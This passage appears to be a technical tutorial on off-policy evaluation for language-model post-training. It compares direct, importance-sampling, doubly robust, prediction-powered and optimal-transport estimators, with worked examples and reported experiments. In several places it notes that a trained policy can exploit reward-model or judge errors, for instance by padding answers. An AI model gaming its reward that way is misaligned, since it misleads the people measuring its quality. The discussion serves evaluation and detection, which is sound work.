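Scoring the new policy's answers with a fitted reward model requires no importance ratios, and the resulting estimate varies little from sample to sample. Its bias is the average of r − r′ over the new policy's answers. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) points out that developers fit the reward model without knowing the new policy, so it may be accurate mainly on actions that the new policy rarely takes. Jiang and Li add that this bias is generally hard to measure from the data, so a confidence interval around the estimate can be misleading.

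### Correcting the predictions with old labels

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the old labels to correct it:

(1/N) Σ r(ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σ wᵢ (r′ᵢ − rᵢ).

The estimate is unbiased if either the reward model or the weights are correct. If the reward model is correct, the differences r′ᵢ − rᵢ average to zero, so the weights don't matter. The correction removes the reward model's bias if the weights are correct.

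Dudík and colleagues show that when both parts are wrong, their errors multiply. The bias is the average over the new policy's answers of

(r − r′) × (1 − μ/μ̂),

where μ̂ is the value the team uses for the old policy's probability. If the reward model overrates every answer by 0.3 and the recorded probabilities are 10% too high, the bias is 0.3 × 0.09, or about 0.03. The direct method would be off by the full 0.3.

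"Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning" tested the estimators on nine classification datasets, revealing the outcome of only one randomly chosen label per item. The direct method had by far the largest bias, because its linear reward model was too simple. Importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust one varied less. These problems had between 4 and 26 possible actions, vastly fewer than the number of answers a language model can give.

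Jiang and Li extended the estimator to sequences of decisions. They work backwards from the end of the episode with

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ (rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)),

where ρₜ is the ratio for one step, Q̂ predicts the total reward that will follow an action, and V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the new policy's choices. This requires a critic that predicts the new policy's returns.

They also proved a limit on what any unbiased estimator can achieve. Their hardest case assumes that the state is the entire history and that the only reward comes at the end, which describes a language-model agent well. The variance for one episode is then at least

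Σ E[(ρ₁ × … × ρₜ₋₁)² Var(V(sₜ))],

where the variance inside the sum comes from what the environment does next, including the final reward. The policy's own choice of tokens adds nothing to this limit. For a plain text answer and a deterministic grader, perfect predictions would leave only the variation between prompts. But random tool results and disagreement between annotators remain, and the squared weights multiply their variance. In the earlier example with 10,000-token answers, the average squared weight was about 55.

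The correction also needs labels that weren't used to train the policy or the reward model. A reward model fits its training labels unusually well, so its errors on them look too small. This rules out the comparisons a team is most likely to have, unless it held some back from training. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the evaluation data into parts, correcting each part with a reward model fitted to the others, and averaging the results. Each reward model is then independent of the labels used to correct it, but the policy still must not have been trained on any of the labels.

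### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a simpler correction for cases where labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution:

(1/N) Σ r(ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (r′ᵢ − rᵢ).

This is the doubly robust estimator with every weight set to 1. The 95% confidence interval extends

1.96 × √(Var(r − r′)/n + Var(r)/N)

on each side, so accurate predictions make it narrow even with few labels. In one application, the method needed 189 labelled images to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, while labels alone needed 449. Treating the predictions as if they were labels gave intervals that missed the true value in every application that Angelopoulos and colleagues tried. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), which compares the method with an earlier one from 2020, finds that prediction-powered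 intervals have valid coverage but that the earlier method needs very strong assumptions.

Poor predictions can make the confidence interval wider than it would be with the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the predictions by a tuned weight λ, which is close to zero when the predictions are useless. If unlabelled examples are plentiful and the predictions have correlation c with the labels, the best λ reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction c². A correlation of 0.6 saves 36% of the labels, and 0.9 saves 81%.

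For pass-or-fail judgements, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes estimating the judge's error rates on a small labelled set and building them into a statistical test. In the basic correction, if a judge accepts a fraction *a* of good answers, *b* of bad answers and *q* of all answers, the true fraction of good answers is (*q* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). With *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.7, this is 0.75. But if the new policy has learned to produce bad answers that the judge accepts, and *b* has risen to 0.4, the true fraction is 0.6. Error rates measured on an older model's answers would miss this rise, and the estimate would still be 0.75.

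Prediction-powered inference has the same problem. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that if the labels come from another model's answers, the estimate is biased by the difference between the reward model's average error on those answers and its average error on the new model's answers.

### The estimators on the three-answer example

In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, we can use the training reward r as the predictor and the better reward r′ as the trusted label. They differ only on C, where r is 0.9 and r′ is 0.3. The new policy's true average is 0.34.

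| Estimator | Expected estimate | Standard error with 100 old labels | Estimate from ten old labels, 7 on A and 3 on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Weighted importance sampling | About 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Doubly robust | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

(The standard errors assume that the team can sample and score as many new answers as it likes.)

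The old policy wrote C only 10% of the time, so the average overrating on the old labeled answers is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Prediction-powered inference subtracts this from 0.64 to get 0.58. But the new policy writes C half the time, so its average overrating is 0.30 and the true value is 0.34. The remaining bias of 0.24 is the interaction term from the policy–reward grid. In effect, the method fills in the grid's missing cell from the other three, 0.64 + 0.30 − 0.36 = 0.58, which is right only if there is no interaction. The standard error is also small, so with 100 labels a typical 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.62, far above the true value.

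The doubly robust estimator multiplies C's error by its weight of 5, which gives 0.64 − 0.1 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.34. This is correct on average, but individual estimates can be far off. A sample of ten old labels contains no C 35% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.64 again. One C gives 0.34, two give 0.04 and three give −0.26, even though no answer scores below 0.2.

The doubly robust estimate is also noisier here than ordinary importance sampling, which is the same estimator with every prediction set to zero, because zero is closer than 0.9 to C's true score. A constant prediction of 0.34 would be better still, reducing the standard error from 0.09 to 0.01. Similarly, Jiang and Li found that the doubly robust estimator with a constant guess beat both forms of importance sampling most of the time in Mountain Car, a standard control problem. After overoptimisation, the training reward may be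 a worse predictor than a constant.

Weighted importance sampling does so well here partly by luck. C's true score is close to the new policy's average, so having too many or too few Cs in the sample has little effect on the estimate.

### How post-training corresponds to off-policy evaluation

The same pieces appear in both fields under different names:

| Off-policy evaluation | Post-training |
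|---|---|
| Logged data from the behaviour policy | Labelled answers from an older model |
| Direct method | Scoring new answers with the old reward model |
| Bias of the direct method | Overoptimisation, once training has increased the bias |
| Importance sampling | Reweighting old labels by how much more or less probable each answer has become |
| Overlap | How often the older model wrote the kinds of answers that the new one prefers |
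| Collecting data with the target policy | Having the new model's answers graded |

A training curve of reward-model scores is therefore a series of direct-method estimates. Their bias is worse than usual because RLHF steers the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

Scoring the new answers with a reference grader is still the direct method, but the policy has not been trained against that grader's errors. Human labels for the new answers remove the need for a predictor.

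### Where the correspondence breaks down

A language-model developer can sample thousands of new answers privately and have people grade them before any user sees one, whereas an advertiser learns whether people click on a new advertisement only by showing it to them. The new language model's behaviour is therefore easy to observe, but trusted labels are scarce. Much of the classical theory of off-policy evaluation addresses settings like the advertiser's, where a new policy can't be tested without exposing users to it.

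Agents are an exception when their actions affect real systems. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) addresses cases where a team can't run the new agent in its real environment. The method learns a simulator from logged episodes and runs the new agent inside it, so it doesn't need the old agent's probabilities. It is essentially a direct method, and its estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts what happens after actions the old agent rarely took.

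Classical theory also assumes a fixed reward. If a team has replaced r with r′ since annotators labelled the old answers, it has to grade those answers again under r′ before reweighting them. This is quick when r′ is a program or a model, but if r′ is a new set of instructions for human annotators, the team might as well have them grade the new model's answers instead.

### Matching answers by meaning

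OTROPE, which stands for optimal transport-based robust off-policy evaluation, dates from September 2026. It replaces importance ratios with similarity of meaning, so it also works for models whose token probabilities are not available. An embedding model first turns each prompt and answer into a vector. OTROPE then gives the labelled old answers non-negative weights vᵢ that sum to 1, chosen so that the weighted old answers lie as close as possible to the new ones. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability that would turn one set into the other. The estimate is

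(1/N) Σ r(ỹⱼ) + Σ vᵢ (r′ᵢ − rᵢ).

Because the weights are free, the exact solution assigns each new answer's share, 1/N, to the nearest labelled answer. OTROPE thus assumes that the predictor makes the same error on a new answer as on the most similar old one. In practice, Xiang and colleagues add a smoothing term that spreads each share over several neighbours.

In the three-answer example, half of the new answers are C. If the old labels include at least one C, exact matching gives C half of the weight, and the estimate is 0.64 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.34, however many labelled Cs there are. A set of ten labels includes a C 65% of the time. Otherwise the new Cs are matched to labelled As or Bs, on which the predictor makes no error, and the estimate is 0.64. OTROPE avoids the doubly robust estimator's large swings, but it can't correct for a predictor error that is absent from the labelled answers.

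Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the predictor becomes accurate, or if the old answers cover the same region of the embedding space as the new ones and the predictor's error varies smoothly within it. Smoothness is a strong assumption after reinforcement learning. If a policy has learned to pad its answers and the embedding mostly captures their topic, a padded answer will lie close to a concise one on the same subject, and OTROPE will apply the wrong correction.

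The proven rate of convergence is also slow. One term in the bound is proportional to n^(−1/d₀), where n is the number of labels and d₀ measures how many dimensions the embeddings effectively occupy. Xiang and colleagues estimate d₀ at about 24 for their chatbot data, so halving this term takes about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many labels. The actual error may fall faster, since this is an upper bound.

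The main experiments estimate how often people prefer a model's answers to those from a pool of other models. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the labels were 1,600 human judgements of Koala-13B's answers in Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the labels were 1,400 judgements of three open models' answers from RewardBench 2. Five small language models supplied the predictions, and the table shows average errors when these were combined by majority vote.

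| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 0.843 | 0.755 | 0.607 |
| Error of importance sampling | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Error of the doubly robust estimator | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.093 |
| Error of prediction-powered inference | 0.122 | 0.124 | 0.108 |
| Error of PPI++ | 0.135 | 0.365 | 0.234 |
| Error of DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |
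| Error of OTROPE | 0.088 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| Fresh labels that would match OTROPE's error | About 11 | About 120 | About 490 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in every column. PPI++'s poor results make sense because a smaller λ pulls the estimate towards the average of the old labels, which is the old model's win rate.

The last row is a calculation and was not part of the experiment. It gives the number of randomly sampled answers from the new model that would need labels to estimate its win rate with the same average error. For Claude, 11 new labels would give an estimate as accurate as OTROPE's from 1,400 old ones. OTROPE estimated GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rate very accurately, so matching it would take hundreds of new labels.

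The comparison with importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator is less informative because Xiang and colleagues had no token probabilities and estimated the importance ratios with a classifier. A team that trains its own model and logs its probabilities could calculate better ratios, although they would still be very noisy for long answers.

The repeated runs also provide little information about uncertainty. For Claude, each of the ten runs drew 1,400 of the 1,408 available labelled comparisons, so the data hardly changed. OTROPE's error still had a standard deviation of 0.083 between runs, nearly as large as the average error. Overlap was poor there too, since 94% of the new answers were more than twice as far from the nearest old answer as from another new one.

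Xiang and colleagues call OTROPE reasonably robust to the choice of embedding, but their results are mixed. When they replaced the embedding model with simple word counts, the majority-vote error fell to 0.007 for GPT-3.5-Turbo but rose from 0.029 to 0.114 for GPT-4. When they compressed the embeddings to 64 dimensions, instead of the 128 used in the main experiments, the errors were 0.088 for GPT-4 and 0.106 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Prediction-powered inference, which ignores the embedding, had an error of 0.108 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so OTROPE lost almost all of its advantage on that model at 64 dimensions.

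The simulations were more favourable to OTROPE than a real evaluation would be, because its embedding contained exactly the feature that had shifted and that determined the score. With a moderate shift and 1,000 labels, OTROPE's error was 0.20, compared with 1.14 for the doubly robust estimator and 2.06 for prediction-powered inference. When only the spread of the answers changed, prediction-powered inference was slightly more accurate than OTROPE.

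### The same correction used for training

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a doubly robust estimate as a training objective. Their data are ordinary preference comparisons. The old policy wrote answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt, and an annotator chose one, with z = 1 for y₁ and z = 0 for y₂. A preference model g predicts the probability that one answer beats another. The aim is to maximise the probability that people prefer the new policy's answer to the old one's, which they estimate for each comparison as

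½ [G(y₁) + G(y₂)] + ½ (w₁ − w₂)(z − g(y₁, y₂)).

G(y₁) is the predicted probability that a new answer beats y₁, averaged over answers sampled from the new policy. The last term corrects the prediction using the annotator's choice. In the three-answer example, if the training rewards are Bradley–Terry scores, the predicted probability that C beats B is σ(0.4), or about 0.6. The weights of C and B are 5 and 1, so if an annotator prefers B, the correction is ½ × (5 − 1) × (0 − 0.6) = −1.2. This comparison is strong evidence against the new policy, because it writes C five times as often as before. If both answers have the same weight, the correction is zero, because training hasn't favoured either over the other.

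The training method, doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), maximises this estimate minus a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on its performance in which the errors in the preference model and in the assumed old policy appear only as a product. The corresponding bound for PPO includes the full error of the reward model, and the one for DPO includes the full error in the assumed old policy.

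They first tested the estimator on generated film reviews, where they knew the true preference probability to be 0.681. They replaced the preference model's predictions with random numbers to make them wrong, and replaced the old policy's probabilities with those of a model without the fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the estimate was still fairly accurate with either fault alone, given enough data, but with both faults the error was large and hardly shrank beyond 800 comparisons.

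When DRPO was used for training, GPT-4o preferred its summaries to those of seven DPO variants in between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons. DRPO also clearly beat PPO and standard DPO at summarization. The results for dialogue were closer. With a Bradley–Terry preference model, DRPO won 57% of comparisons with PPO and roughly tied with DPO. A more general preference model gave the best results on that dataset.

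The guarantee requires bounded importance ratios, and Xu and colleagues clip large ones to stabilise training. Clipping weakens the correction where the policy has moved furthest, so the objective there depends more on the preference model's predictions.

### When to estimate and when to buy new labels

For text answers, labelling a random sample from the new model should be the default. About 100 labels estimate a win rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, and about 400 estimate it to within 5, however much the new model differs from the old one. In the three-answer example, ten labels on the new model's answers are as precise as about 150 on the old model's answers with ordinary importance sampling, or about 650 with the doubly robust estimator. Weighted importance sampling would need only about 11 old labels by the large-sample approximation, but a team can't know in advance that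 it will work this well.

An automatic grader can then reduce the number of fresh labels needed. The team uses it to score a much larger sample of new answers, then combines these scores with the fresh labels using PPI++. This meets the method's main assumption because the labelled and unlabelled answers now come from the same model. A grader that was not used in training is a better choice than the training reward. In the example, the training reward has a correlation of 0.60 with the true reward on the old policy's answers but only 0.01 on the new policy's. Using it as the grader would therefore reduce the number of labels needed by 36% for the old policy and by almost nothing for the new one. Plain prediction-powered inference with the training reward would need about seven times as many fresh labels as using the labels alone.

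Old labels are more useful for choosing between several models that are all close to the one that wrote the answers. The answers should be short enough to keep the importance weights stable. The labels should follow the current standard, and the team should not have trained on them. Jiang and Li make this kind of choice by estimating each candidate's value, subtracting a multiple of its standard error, and picking the candidate with the highest result. If no result exceeds the current policy's value, they keep the current policy. In Mountain Car, this rule led to larger improvements with the doubly robust estimator than with importance sampling. When Jiang and Li deliberately supplied bad candidates, the two estimators were about equally safe with 5,000 episodes of data.

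The average importance weight should be close to 1, so it gives a quick check on whether the old labels are usable. In the sample with seven As and three Bs, it is 0.53, a sign that the old data miss much of what the new policy writes. In a simulation with a large shift, Xiang and colleagues found that the average was at most 0.0006 in 95% of datasets. With weights that small, the correction almost vanishes, and the doubly robust estimate is nearly the same as the direct method's.

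A team should also buy trusted labels before correcting a judge for a suspected bias, because only those labels can show whether people share the judge's preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a correction for length. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, people tended to rate longer summaries higher, with a correlation of 0.79. Correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 0.52 to 0.43. The correction helped on another dataset, where the human labels didn't favour length.

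The team can label some of the new answers at a higher rate than others. For example, it might label 50% of the answers on which two automatic graders disagree and 5% of the rest. It then has to weight each label by the inverse of its selection probability, so each label counts 2 in the first group and 20 in the second. This is importance sampling again, but the team chooses the probabilities and can make sure that none is close to zero.
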